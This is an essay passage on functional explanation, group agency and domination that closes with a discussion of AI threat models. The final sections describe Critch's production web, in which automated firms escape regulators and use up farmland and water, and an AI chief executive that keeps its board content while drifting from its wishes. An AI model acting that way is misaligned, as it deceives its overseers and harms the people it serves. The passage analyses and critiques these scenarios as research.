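Reinforcement doesn't need rivals, so it appeals to anyone who wants to explain practices by their benefit to a single society. A person or group tries something, the result is satisfactory, and the practice continues. Van Parijs thought this was by far the most important mechanism for functional explanation in social science. He agreed with Elster that every such explanation needs a mechanism. He also sided with Elster against Cohen on evidence, because he thought that social scientists, who can rarely experiment, never have enough evidence for a functional explanation without a mechanism. He disagreed with Elster about how often a mechanism is available.

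He contrasted reinforcement with natural selection. Selection removes firms or animals along with their features, whereas reinforcement removes or keeps a feature inside a firm or animal that survives. Reinforcement therefore depends on whether the results satisfy someone, not on how many offspring or branches they lead to. It can explain a change within one firm, while selection explains a change in a population. Reinforcement also requires somebody to notice, however dimly and occasionally, that the practice and the result go together.

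Elster didn't accept learning from results as a functional explanation because, under his conditions, the beneficiaries must not recognise the link between the institution and its benefit. Van Parijs answered that the recognition can be faint, and that most people may be unaware of the link most of the time. Jackson placed such cases between planned and wholly unnoticed functions, since people may keep an institution for a benefit they discovered only after it existed. An example is a restaurant owner who keeps the practice of tipping because it saves her from hiring a floor manager.

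In one version of reinforcement, people search only when they are dissatisfied. For example, a grocer wants to take at least £200 a week and has six possible opening timetables, which would bring in £120, £150, £180, £210, £230 and £260. He starts with the £150 timetable and tries others at random until one brings in enough. He is equally likely to end up with any of the three that satisfy him, so he finds the best one only a third of the time. The takings explain why the shop keeps its hours, but only because they are high enough. It would be wrong to infer that no other hours would bring in more.

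Elster had noticed this limit. He allowed that such a process could support functional explanation, but said it would explain a state of society by the absence of consequences that upset it, rather than by the presence of consequences that support it. Van Parijs accepted this description and added that not everything that settles into a stable state has a function. A stone with one flat side usually comes to rest on that side, because waves move it easily from any other position and seldom from that one, but nobody would say that it lies flat for the sake of stability. The grocer differs from the stone because his takings affect what he does next.

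Van Parijs applied the mechanism to Cohen's hardest case, the claim that an economic structure exists because it suits the growth of production. In the simplest version, people try several structures, notice which one best develops production, and keep it until new technology makes another one better. But the effects of a structure like capitalism appear only when a whole society changes, so a single village can't discover them by trying it for a year, and a society gets very few trials. If such changes are rare, the society is unlikely to find the best structure, and if they are frequent, no structure lasts long enough to count as suited to its technology.

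Van Parijs's solution was that a society can get rid of bad structures after a few trials if it leaves its structure alone while things go tolerably well and looks for alternatives when they go badly. He saw that Cohen would then have to give up two claims. The best structure would no longer tend to win, since one could expect only that very bad ones don't last. Slow technical progress would also no longer drive change, because people rarely rise up over a missing percentage point of growth, though they do react to slumps that leave both goods unsold and workers unemployed. So Van Parijs proposed that economic structures last when they avoid serious crises, a weaker but more believable claim.

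Change still requires someone to be dissatisfied, and people in the same society are often dissatisfied by different things. Van Parijs considered this the most serious difficulty for functional explanations in Marxism. He thought the shorter working day was a manageable case because it served the long-term interests of both capitalists and workers, and the workers' struggle broke the deadlock that kept each owner from moving first. A historian could then cite both the struggle and the benefit to the whole system without contradiction. But a change from capitalism to socialism would leave the capitalists worse off even in the long run. Most people might want the change and fail to get it, because the outcome depends on each side's strength, and technical progress doesn't necessarily make workers better organised.

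Van Parijs suggested that beliefs about justice might tip the balance. Perhaps people regard an economic structure as legitimate only while its worst-off members do better than they would under another, a standard he took from the American philosopher John Rawls. A structure that stagnates or goes from crisis to crisis fails that standard, so the exploited become angrier and the exploiters lose confidence in their right to resist. He offered no historical evidence for this possibility. He concluded that the conditions for functional explanation in Marxism were worryingly strict, and thought Marxists would be wise to put more effort into other methods, such as game theory.

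Reinforcement may nonetheless account for some of the policies that Marxists explain by capital's needs. Suppose a finance minister raises taxes on profits, investment and revenue fall, and the next minister cuts the tax. The policy that suits investors survives because of its results, and the civil servants who advise each minister may remember why. But the minister is reacting to lost revenue, so a benefit to capital that doesn't affect the budget won't influence him. Reinforcement also favours benefits that come quickly, because a policy whose benefits take 30 years to appear will seldom last long enough for anyone to notice them, unless somebody planned for them. Elster's doubt about explanations by long-term interests is therefore sound when the proposed mechanism is reinforcement.

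### Causes that stand by

Pettit granted that a practice may never have been selected or reinforced, and asked what its function could still explain. He called the missing mechanism an "empty black box", and noticed that the economists who criticised sociologists for it had the same problem. These economists explained ordinary life by self-interest, although people at home or among friends mostly act out of habit, politeness or loyalty rather than calculation.

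His answer was that self-interest can matter even when it isn't causing a person's behaviour. Someone helps a friend because that is what friends do. If the favours become burdensome enough, she starts to consider her own interests and will probably help less. Her self-interest is a standby cause, like a spare generator, which produces no current in normal times but explains why the lights would stay on in a power cut.

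Pettit illustrated this with a ball that rolls along a straight line between two rows of posts. Nothing pushes the ball aside, so it never touches a post. If a gust of wind did push it, the posts would send it back. The posts explain why the ball's straight course is resilient, meaning that it would survive a range of disturbances, but they don't explain how the course began or why it continues when nothing interferes.

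His example from social life was golf clubs. Suppose that they spread simply because people enjoy the game. They are also expensive, close to the city and full of prosperous members, which makes them good places to meet clients. If fees then rise sharply, members ask whether the club is worth the money and notice the business it brings them. Those who leave find that they lose contacts. Fewer members leave than one would have expected, and the clubs survive. On this account, their usefulness to business people explains why golf clubs would survive a rise in fees, but not why they exist.

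The ball is an incomplete example of functional explanation because its straight path doesn't benefit the posts. Like Van Parijs's stone, it shows that something can be stable without having a function. In the golf clubs, the benefit itself brings the members back. A resilience explanation is functional only when losing the effect would prompt people to restore the practice.

A useful practice would not necessarily be restored if it declined. Pettit discussed the theory that unequal pay and status exist because they attract people to important but unpleasant jobs. If inequality declined and those jobs went unfilled, everybody might see the loss, but no individual could fix it by raising one salary. Only a government or similar body could restore the inequality, so the explanation depends on whether such a body would do so. Similarly, a benefit to capital as a whole makes a practice resilient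 only if someone able to restore it would have a reason to do so.

The process that restores a practice doesn't have to be rational. Pettit imagined a country with harsh prison sentences, where new politicians reduce them because they believe, perhaps rightly, that milder ones would cut crime. Eventually someone commits an appalling crime of a type whose penalty they reduced. Newspapers publicise it, the public is outraged, and politicians who want to win the next election have to promise severity in a television soundbite, so the harsh sentences return. They are resilient because they placate public anger, even though no one designed them to do that and the anger isn't calculated.

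Pettit's account saves only part of Cohen's position. Pettit suggested that a consequence law holds when the effect of a practice makes the practice resilient. This is a good reading of a claim such as "capitalist law lasts because it protects property". But under Cohen's law, a practice comes about whenever it would have the effect, and a standby cause can't bring about something that has never existed. Cohen wanted to explain why feudalism gave way to capitalism. Pettit's account would explain, at most, why capitalism would recover from a setback once it existed.

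Elster's demand for a mechanism also survives in a milder form. Pettit requires that the mechanism exist, even if it has never operated, so anyone who claims that golf clubs are resilient must be able to say what would bring members back if they left. Without that, the claim would be as empty as the ones Elster attacked, and harder to refute, because the disturbance that would test it may never happen.

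Evidence for resilience therefore has to come from disturbances. A century of quiet prosperity shows that golf clubs last, but not whether they would survive trouble. A researcher could compare clubs that had to double their fees. If clubs full of solicitors and estate agents lost a tenth of their members, and clubs full of retired teachers lost half, that would support Pettit's explanation, provided that the solicitors weren't just richer. She could check this against equally rich members who had retired and no longer needed clients. If they left in large numbers while the working solicitors stayed, business contacts would be the likely reason. A claim of resilience should also specify what kind of disturbance the practice would survive, and for how long. Pettit described slave-holding in the American South as resilient until the Civil War. Economic interest would have drawn owners back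 to slave-holding even if their religious justifications had weakened, but it did not protect the institution from military defeat.

Resilience can also help explain a practice's history. Pettit noted that if an effect would help a practice recover from a certain type of pressure, and the practice has been through such pressure, the effect probably helped it survive. If golf clubs survived earlier fee increases because members valued their contacts, those contacts are part of the reason golf clubs exist today.

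### Two questions about a function

Sociologists often use the word "function" for two different things. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa argued that sociologists' inability to talk plainly about functions has held back sociological theory. A statement about a function may answer "why is it there?" or "how does it work?" They call the first kind of function a *proper function*. A practice has a proper function if it is there because of some effect, and anyone who claims this must describe the history of selection or reinforcement through which the effect kept the practice there or spread it. They call the second kind a *role function*, which is the part that something plays in a larger system or in somebody's project, whatever its history. Someone who tightens a screw with a table knife gives the knife the role of a screwdriver, but that use doesn't explain why table knives exist.

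Max Weber's work on bureaucracy explains both why bureaucracies spread and how they work. He attributed their spread to their technical superiority to other ways of running armies, roads and railways, and explained how they work by their fixed salaries, written rules and trained officials. Evidence for a role function, meaning what a part does within the organization, is usually easier to get because one can observe what the parts of an office do today. If a practice doesn't have a certain effect, that effect can't explain why the practice exists. For example, finding that a company never follows its official hiring rules would be a good reason to deny that the rules lasted because they improved hiring. Finding that a practice does have the effect makes the explanation possible, but it still needs evidence from the practice's history.

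This distinction gives two readings of the claim that capital needs a reserve of unemployed workers. Read as an answer to "how does it work?", the claim means that unemployed workers keep wages from rising too far and let employers expand quickly in a boom. Historians can test this by comparing booms that began with many unemployed workers to booms that began with few. They may find that "needs" is too strong, because migrants or people leaving the land can have the same effects.

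If "capital wants unemployment" is meant to explain why unemployment exists, it needs a history showing how the effects of unemployment helped cause or sustain it. Competition between firms can't supply that history, because unemployment isn't a feature of any one firm. A mill owner who paid idle men to wait for the next boom would bear the whole cost of a reserve from which his rivals could also hire. Design would supply a history if a government had kept unemployment high on purpose, which cabinet papers might show. Reinforcement would supply one if governments tried full employment, disliked the inflation or strikes that came with it, and gave it up.

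Marx's account of the English farmers who answered rising wages with machinery fits a standby cause of unemployment, though it doesn't give unemployment a proper function. The loss of cheap labour led to the response that restored it, much as higher fees led Pettit's golfers to reconsider the value of their clubs. This implies that unemployment among farm labourers was resilient as long as farmers could buy machines to replace them, but not that a whole economy would respond in the same way or as quickly. Anyone who extends Marx's account to modern capitalism also has to explain why unemployment stayed so low in Britain in the 1950s.

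## What it takes to pursue an end, and what it takes to hold power

The English farmers kept restoring a surplus of labourers that none of them wanted. Whether English farming pursued a reserve of labour depends on what "pursued" means. People use that word, and others such as "wants" and "seeks", for at least four different relations between a system and an end.

### Four things "pursue" can mean

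A system may tend towards an end. A cup of tea, for example, tends towards the temperature of the room. An observer can establish this by watching cups that start out hotter or colder, without knowing why it happens.

A system may have parts that persist because they produce the end. For example, Arctic foxes have thick fur because it kept earlier foxes warm. Showing this requires evidence that parts with that effect have lasted longer or spread further than parts without it. There need not be any trend, since the fur may have kept the same thickness for thousands of years.

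Some systems correct departures from an end. When a house gets cold, part of the thermostat registers the cold and switches on the boiler, which would not otherwise have run. Reheated tea also returns to room temperature, but only because heat flows out of it. As with resilience, evidence that a system corrects departures has to come from disturbances, and it must also show what registered the departure.

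A system may also represent an end and choose means to it. A woman who wants to keep warm can light a fire, mend the window or stay with her sister. If she reads in July that coal will be scarce, she may buy some at once, although she is not yet cold. A thermostat can't do this, because it responds only to cold that has already come. The best evidence that a system has an end in this sense is that it changes its means in response to new information. A record of the end, as in a diary or a company's plan, also helps.

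In the ordinary sense, a system wants an end only if it represents that end and chooses means to it. "Capital wants growth" seems to mean that capital does both, but the evidence people give for it usually supports a weaker claim.

| What "capital wants growth" could mean | Evidence it needs | How the claim fares |
|---|---|---|
| Capital tends to grow | Figures for total capital over long periods | True of industrial countries in the long run, apart from slumps and wars |
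| Firms and habits persist because they produce growth | Firms that reinvest outgrow similar firms that don't | Plausible for each firm's own growth, but not for the growth of capital as a whole |
| Capital corrects falls in growth | Slumps in which the fall itself sets off the recovery | True of some slumps at most |
| Capital represents growth and chooses means to it | A body that makes plans for all capital | False, though firms and governments make plans of their own |

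Competition can spread a practice while capital as a whole shrinks, as it did with the harsh mills.

It is harder to say whether capital corrects falls in growth. After a slump has ruined some firms, the survivors can buy machinery cheaply and hire at low wages, so investment may become profitable again. But a slump can also make itself worse. When sales fall, each firm lays off workers to protect itself, and those workers then buy less from other firms. In the London Review of Books, Elster credited the economist John Maynard Keynes with showing that responses like this, though sensible for each firm, may deepen a crisis. Governments sometimes end slumps by spending money or lowering interest rates, but then the correction comes from officials with aims of their own, such as creating jobs or winning the next election.

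The claim that capital "wants" something is defensible if it means that capital tends to grow because competition favours firms that reinvest. Historians can check that explanation, and it doesn't imply that capital has a plan.

### Companies, cartels and markets

An organisation may be able to want something in the full sense, without having a mind like a person's. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, summarised a theory that he had developed with Pettit. On this theory, an agent is anything that meets three conditions:

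- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
- It has states that encode how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals.
- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals, in line with its beliefs.

List argued that some organised groups meet these conditions because social scientists can't explain what those groups do without treating them as agents. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and political scientists have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. He held that if we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. Physicists believe in gravity for the same kind of reason. The argument doesn't apply to the pedestrians in a street, because treating them as one agent would explain nothing. It doesn't apply to strikers either,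 who act together while each remains a separate agent.

A vote can show that a company's beliefs are not simply those of most of its directors. Suppose three directors are considering a new plant, and all agree that it will be profitable only if demand rises.

| | Will demand rise? | If demand rises, will the plant pay? | Will the plant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
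| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board voted on each question separately, it would commit the company to a contradiction. To avoid this, it might vote only on whether demand will rise and whether the plant would then pay, and accept what the answers imply. The company would then build the plant on the belief that it will pay, which only one director holds. If the plan rested on three assumptions and each director doubted a different one, every assumption would pass by two votes to one, and the company would act on a belief that no director held. This is a good reason to call the belief the company's own, even though it depends entirely on the directors' views and the rule for combining them. Elster could have accepted this, since he already called firms collective actors.

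A railway company may therefore qualify as a group agent. Its managers treat certain forecasts and accounts as settled, the board sets targets, and the staff change the timetable when a forecast changes. Not every company qualifies. If the founder decides everything, the company only carries out his aims, and if each department works from a different forecast, it is hard to say what the company believes.

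A cartel is less likely to qualify as a group agent. Suppose five cement makers meet once a year to fix a price. Each has its own forecasts and wants its own profit, and each will cheat if it expects to get away with it. They resemble List's strikers. But the cartel could become a group agent if the firms set up a joint office that sells all their cement, forecasts demand, adjusts quotas and fines cheats. An investigator could check whether, when demand fell, the office followed a procedure for cutting every firm's quota or the firms haggled for a year and then ended the cartel. Only the first would suggest a group agent.

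The capitalist class is more like the cartel without an office. Cohen thought that members of a ruling class could arrive at a common policy without ever holding an assembly. He wrote that they meet "in overlapping milieux of government, recreation, and practical affairs" (quoted in Castro Araújo, *Teleology & Conspiracy*, 2025). Such meetings could explain how employers come to share a view of trade unions. But exporters and firms that sell only at home often disagree about tariffs, and the class has no rule for reaching one decision when they do.

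A market fails the test more clearly. Buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and no procedure turns these opposed wishes into a goal of the market's own. One might still call prices the market's beliefs, since they rise when goods become scarce.

### Aims that predict well

Daniel Dennett offered a less demanding standard. He counted as an agent anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", meaning that we can predict it well by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. A chess program qualifies, because the easiest way to predict its next move is to ask which move would help it win.

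By this standard, even a market can look like an agent. Suppose three joiners can each make one table, at costs of £20, £40 and £60, and three buyers would pay up to £120, £70 and £50. An economist who assumes the market aims at the largest total gain for buyers and sellers will predict two sales. The first adds £100 to the total gain (£120 − £20) and the second adds £30 (£70 − £40), but a third would reduce it by £10 (£50 − £60). If the joiners compete, the prediction is correct, because the price settles between £50 and £60, where two joiners will sell and two buyers will buy.

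Suppose that one joiner buys out the other two and charges every buyer the same price. He makes £100 by selling one table at £120 but only £80 by selling two at £70 each, so he sells one. The total gain falls from £130 to £100. Another joiner may start a business if he expects a profit, but nobody acts in order to restore the total. The assumed aim predicted sales only while the sellers competed, and we have to know how the sales came about to know when the prediction will fail.

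List also thought that Dennett's standard confuses evidence of agency with agency itself. Good predictions are a reason to suspect that something is an agent, but it is one because it has beliefs and goals and acts on them. An investigator who suspects that a company is an agent can look for its beliefs and goals in its minutes and procedures. In the market for tables, she would find only the beliefs and goals of the buyers and sellers. List's objection resembles the missing-mechanism argument, because in both cases a description fits the facts without showing why it fits.

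Not everyone accepts that companies have beliefs and goals. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts group agency with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's evolutionary research on how people synchronise their intentions. A hunting party may be no more than people with synchronised intentions. But if a company were no more than that, it could not act on a belief that most of its directors reject, as the company in the plant example does.

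List went on to describe a group agent as a special case of artificial intelligence whose "hardware" is social rather than electronic. Group agents and AI systems both combine information from several sources, and have to revise their beliefs and keep them reasonably consistent. But what a group believes and does depends at every moment on what its members think and do. An AI system's designers influence its behaviour, but once it is running it may need little from any human being.

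The comparison matters most to List when something goes wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the legal responsibility assigned to individuals never seemed to match the harm. List argued that courts could avoid such gaps by holding the company itself responsible, and that holding AI systems responsible might sometimes be defensible too. He thought regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system can act as a moral agent, which requires more than pursuing goals, or if someone else has accepted liability. Philosophers are still working on the comparison. The programme for *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 workshop of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether a group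 agent made up of people and AI systems can deserve blame.

List compares single organisations with single AI systems. This comparison gives no reason to treat a market as an agent, whoever or whatever trades in it.

### Whether only agents can dominate

Some philosophers think that only agents can hold power over people. Neorepublican political philosophers, such as Pettit and Frank Lovett, define domination as an unchecked ability to interfere with someone's choices, whether or not one uses it. A slave owner who never gives orders still dominates his slaves, because he could start at any time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Lovett holds that "to be dominated is to have a master". A storm may ruin a farmer, but it doesn't dominate him, because a complaint of domination is a complaint against other people.

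The dominator can be a group agent or a less organised collection of people. Lovett calls people a latent team if they have already solved the problem of acting together, or are about to. A homeless man who walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet faces such a team, because any diner who objects can expect the staff and the other diners to help remove him. Employers in a small town may also be a latent team, if each can count on the others to refuse work to a union organiser. So on Lovett's account, a capitalist class could dominate workers without being a group agent.

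The political theorist William Clare Roberts finds a different idea in Marx, that the market dominates everyone who depends on it, including capitalists. In Truthout's *Dismantling Domination*, he says that capitalists "must act as they do or be replaced by other, more effective capitalists". He calls this domination impersonal because each person's livelihood depends on the decisions of many others, which nobody can predict or control. A baker who thinks rye bread is better for his customers must still bake white bread if that is what pays, much as a slave must do his work whatever he thinks of it. The baker can't contest the market from inside it either, because selling better or cheaper bread only puts pressure on other bakers.

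The resemblance to slavery is imperfect. A slave can plead with his owner, who could relent. The baker's customers never decided to stop him baking rye, and none of them could release him by changing her mind. The argument also risks making domination too common. If depending on the uncoordinated choices of strangers were enough, people would dominate one another wherever they buy and sell. The complaint would then be about trade as such and have little to do with capitalism in particular. Defenders of Roberts can reply that people made markets and can change them, which is not true of storms. They can also say that some people are much more exposed than others. A baker with a field of potatoes can survive a bad year, whereas his hired assistant may not get through a bad month. The philosopher Ben Burgis uses this second point against Roberts. He reads Marx as saying that market dynamics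 produce capitalism only in combination with a workforce that owns no property and has to sell its labour.

The assistant's position is also the hardest to describe on Lovett's view. Nineteenth-century American labour reformers argued that workers had to find a master because other people owned all the land and tools. Suppose a woman who has to earn her living has not yet taken a job. No employer has power over her, yet she will soon have to give one that power. Neorepublicans usually answer that laws and markets make domination possible but don't themselves dominate anyone. This explains the power of the employer she ends up with, but not her lack of freedom before she is hired. Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage* suggests a middle position, that domination is always a relation between people, though the powerful may not be to blame for their power.

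Marxists can accept that domination is impersonal without treating capital as an agent. Bonefeld (1995), in *Capital as subject and the existence of labor*, began from the philosopher Max Horkheimer's remark that human beings produce "a reality which increasingly enslaves them". He criticised the Marxist theorist Bob Jessop for treating capital as a subject with requirements of its own. Bonefeld argued that anyone who starts by assuming that capital produces itself stops asking how people produce it.

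### Power without anyone to blame

In *Nobody to Shoot?* (2012), Hayward and Lukes debated the same question using the example of housing in older American cities. In the twentieth century, factories left these cities, and so did many white middle-class families seeking lower taxes and better services. The cities lost tax revenue just as large numbers of African Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed affordable homes. Few of the families who left intended this result, and no single family could have prevented it.

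The sociologist Steven Lukes argued that the word "power" applies only where some person or group could have acted otherwise and made a difference. A landlord who turns away Black tenants has power in this sense, and so does an official who could challenge a zoning rule but doesn't. A person with no real choice only passes the constraint on. The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thought the word should also cover constraints with no responsible agent, as long as they come from society, are unequal and can be changed. Otherwise, she argued, students of power would ignore the rules that made moving to the suburbs attractive, such as the right of each suburb to spend its taxes only on its own residents.

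Lukes replied that one can study and fight such rules without calling them power. He also worried that powerful people would escape responsibility by blaming the system. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, federal officials said the Constitution left the first response to the state and the city. But Warren Evans, a sheriff in Michigan, sent help despite his governor's plea to wait for a formal request. If one person in a similar position acted differently, the others may have had more choice than they claimed. Similarly, a mill owner who pays more than his rivals and stays in business casts doubt on their claim that the market forced them to pay so little.

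The test also helps with a newer example from the economist Yanis Varoufakis, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of warehouses where algorithms set workloads, cut hours and dismiss people, and where workers have nobody to appeal to. The company has power over these workers even on Lukes's strict definition, because it could change the algorithm or put a manager in charge of appeals, although the arrangement feels like domination without a dominator. If competition punished every company that made such changes, the constraint would come partly from the market, and Hayward and Lukes would disagree about what to call it.

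### What Elster's objection leaves standing

Elster's best-known attack on the idea of power without agents is a remark about Foucault and Bourdieu in the London Review of Books. He wrote that, with "frictionless ingenuity", they convinced themselves that societies in which nobody can point to an oppressor are "systematically organised for oppression". He gave no example from either writer, and the remark combines two claims that need different evidence.

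One claim is that people can be unfree although nobody in particular is oppressing them. The political theorist Sharon Krause recalled her mother telling her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Her mother didn't invent the rule, and may have thought she was being kind. To show that the rule constrains girls, a researcher could study what happens to those who break it, or compare girls who grow up with it to girls who don't. This ordinary causal claim needs evidence, but not a feedback loop, because it doesn't explain why the rule exists.

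The other claim, suggested by the words "organised for", is that the rule exists because it keeps women in their place, or that the market squeezes wages to make capital grow. Such a claim explains a constraint by its benefits, so the explanation needs a feedback loop unless particular people imposed the constraint for that purpose. Elster thought writers leave the loop out because they assume everything in society benefits someone. Castro Araújo quotes his complaint that this assumption leaves no room for "elements of sound and fury in social life".

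Roberts's main claim is mostly of the first kind, because he describes what market dependence does to people. He adds that capitalists who behave differently lose their place to others. This is a feedback loop, but it explains only why surviving firms behave alike. He would need a further argument to say that the market dominates people for the sake of capital's growth.

Elster also objects to goals without a subject, and this objection applies to some claims about power. If holding power means being able to impose one's will, capital can't hold it, because capital has no will. Lovett and Lukes would agree, and would look instead for the people who hold power. If power can also mean a social constraint that people could remove, as Hayward proposes, then a market can have power over a baker, just as a river can have power over a valley, and saying so ascribes no purpose to the market. Lukes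 feared that such talk can make a human arrangement sound like a fact of nature, as the comparison with a river does.

Writers often move from describing a constraint to explaining why it lasts, and one case in Hayward's housing example justifies that move. Some suburbs banned apartment buildings, which kept out people who could only afford to rent. Because those people lived elsewhere, they couldn't vote in the suburb, and its officials answered only to the residents whom the ban suited. The ban's effect helped keep it in force, which is a feedback loop even if some residents never thought about the people they were excluding. This loop explains why the ban lasted, but not why the suburb first adopted it, and it doesn't give the housing market a purpose.

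## AI-run markets and states whose results nobody intends

Some writers on artificial intelligence make claims about markets and states that resemble Marxist claims about capital. They argue that a system in which AI makes most of the decisions people used to make could push people aside, or pursue its own survival, although no participant intends it. Most of these claims are forecasts, whereas Elster and Cohen argued about how to explain things that already exist. A forecast needs a mechanism even more than such an explanation does, because nobody can yet collect the instances that Cohen would accept in place of one.

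### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told several versions of a story in which humanity dies out and no single person or AI system is the cause. In the first version, competing companies sell software that studies a firm's cash flow and internal messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and it soon takes over management jobs at every level. Firms that keep people in charge take longer to close deals and fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another. They form what Critch called a production web, which can run without supplies from outside firms.

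People do well at first. Goods are cheap, so nobody can show a court that the firms harm consumers. Once the firms stop using banks run by people, regulators can't track what they do. Eventually everyone agrees that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, but by then the factories are well defended and people can't live without them. The firms then use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

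Other versions have the same ending. The software replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate themselves and keep up with the firms. Countries that relax their rules attract the automated firms and prosper, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. In a fast version, programs that trade in a new digital currency are, by the second year, building factories that build more factories.

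Critch called such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whichever participants carry out which steps. His example was a group walking to a restaurant, in which the person in front may change several times, and if one walker wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. He attributed this robustness to a control loop. In the production web, the loop is competitive pressure, which eliminates slower ways of producing, including those that depend on people. He therefore thought one could forecast that automated systems would replace people, even without knowing whose jobs would go first.

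This applies Cohen's position to the future. The consequence law would be that firms hand a task to AI whenever doing so would let them produce faster. An economist could test this law without knowing why firms behave this way, by comparing tasks that AI speeds up with tasks that it doesn't. Elster would ask for the feedback loop, and selection among firms can supply one. Firms that automate grow faster, so they come to hold most of the capital. The explanation is also partly intentional, because managers buy the software to make money.

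The feedback loop explains the spread of automation but not human extinction, because extinction doesn't help any firm outgrow its rivals. It would be a side effect, like the shrinking of capital as a whole when harsh mills outcompete mild ones. To explain it, Critch needs only an ordinary causal path from automated firms to people without food or water. His restaurant example doesn't supply one, because the walkers arrive at a place where each of them wants to eat, whereas nobody in the production web wants extinction.

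Critch chose not to treat these processes as agents because he thought it would cause more confusion than it was worth. For readers who wanted to, he suggested an informal definition that counts a process as an agent if it runs on several other agents and tends to keep going when someone interferes with one of them. By that definition, the group of walkers and a long queue would both be agents. The definition describes resilience, which a system can have without goals or beliefs.

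### Explaining by roles

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped to develop the concept and commented on it online as tkgilbert, thought it should leave out particular agents because roles, such as producer and consumer, explain these outcomes better than the behaviour of particular firms does. In his view, a researcher should ask whether the market has monopolies, whether companies are likely to capture their regulators, and whether workers have unions, rather than what one firm may do.

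An individualist can accept most of this. Competition makes the owner's character matter less, as Mandel argued about wages. But a role explains what a firm does only if it leaves the firm one sensible course. A grocer with a hundred rivals has to charge roughly what they charge, but the only electricity company in a region can choose between high prices, low prices and neglecting its power lines, so explaining its choice requires knowing who runs it and what they want. Gilbert's question about monopolies helps a researcher decide when she can ignore particular firms.

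Gilbert's and Critch's remedies could also conflict. Gilbert thought disaster was most likely to come from market failures that might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. Antitrust law usually aims to increase competition, whereas Critch wanted to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and make dealings between firms more cooperative. If a regulator split one dominant AI firm into five, each would have more reason than the original firm to cut back on human supervision.

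### The step at which a firm turns against its owners

Critics of the production web asked at which step an automated firm starts to act against its shareholders. If each firm's AI were aligned with the shareholders, meaning that it tried to do what they want, the firm would still automate, trade with other automated firms and reinvest most of its profits. Competition explains why the firm produces so much, but not why its owners never receive any of the proceeds. If water became scarce, an AI that served the owners would secure water for them, as it would secure electricity for the factory. It would also tell the board if the firm were heading for a disaster that the owners would hate.

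A critic who shares Elster's demand for microfoundations can accept that competition is fierce and that nobody intends the result, but still asks what each participant does, and why, between the first purchase of software and the loss of the water supply. The story's simple answer is that the firms' real objectives lie in software that developers trained to yield productive business practices. But then the software in each firm is separately pursuing the wrong goal, so better software would prevent the disaster, and the impersonal process would explain little of it.

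Critch had described boards that could no longer tell whether their firms served people or merely appeased them. In reply to the critics, he explained how a board might reach that point. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors correct its course. Then they notice that these meetings slow the firm down, and they tell the AI to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because their rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree on a limit, and antitrust law may prevent an agreement. Each director acts for an understandable reason, as the two firms do when both pay low wages.

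That is a real microfoundation. The critics replied that an AI which keeps its owners content while moving further from what they want is plainly misaligned. The dispute is partly about the word "misalignment", since the story involves two failures. The AI must depart from the owners' wishes when they stop checking, and the boards must fail to agree to keep checking. If either failure were absent, the disaster would be much less likely.

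A dispute about quantities matters more. Critch stressed that a system can be very nearly aligned and still go wrong if it acts often enough. If an AI manager departs from the board's wishes once in 10,000 decisions on average, the chance that it makes 10,000 decisions without a departure is only about 37 per cent. Most departures would be harmless, though, and the board could reverse many of the others. The danger comes from departures that add up or nobody can undo.

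The critics thought that firms that serve people lose ground to their competitors very slowly. Suppose that two firms of equal size earn the same return, and that one reinvests 99 per cent of its income while the other reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on its owners. By the time the first has grown ten-thousandfold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold, so it is still more than two-thirds of the first firm's size. Waiting for the owners to make decisions could slow a firm much more than paying them does. If board meetings halved a firm's growth rate, it would grow only a hundredfold while its rival grew ten-thousandfold, and it would end up a hundredth of the rival's size.

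So the forecast depends on how much human supervision slows a firm down, which probably varies with the decision. A firm could let AI set prices every second and still ask the board once a year whether to keep paying dividends. Critch's explanation works best where a rival gains a large advantage from skipping the decisions that protect people.

He also suggested that the parts of rival companies and countries devoted only to production would cooperate with one another better than the countries do, because they have simpler goals. This step has the weakest support, since an American manufacturer that gives its methods to a Chinese competitor does worse than one that sells them. The production web has no rival webs, so selection can't explain its behaviour by what is good for the web. The same is true of capital as a whole.

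Governments could also stop the process. The critics pointed out that a few large states control most of the AI industry, and that such states have regulated companies and invaded countries over threats much smaller than their own destruction. Parliament, for example, limited the working day even though each mill owner gained by breaking the limit. Critch's version with competing countries partly answers this objection, because a state that fears a rival may put off regulation, as a board puts off its meetings.

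A company's share price may also rise in ways that are bad for its shareholders. Managers usually aim to raise the price, but shareholders also breathe the air around the company's factories. An AI manager that raised the share price exactly as instructed could still harm them, even without a strong competitor, because the instruction leaves out most of what they care about.

### States that no longer need their citizens

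*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument from firms to culture and the state. It argues that economies and states serve people partly because people control them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of national output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of that output for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and firms would have less reason to make things for people with little to spend.

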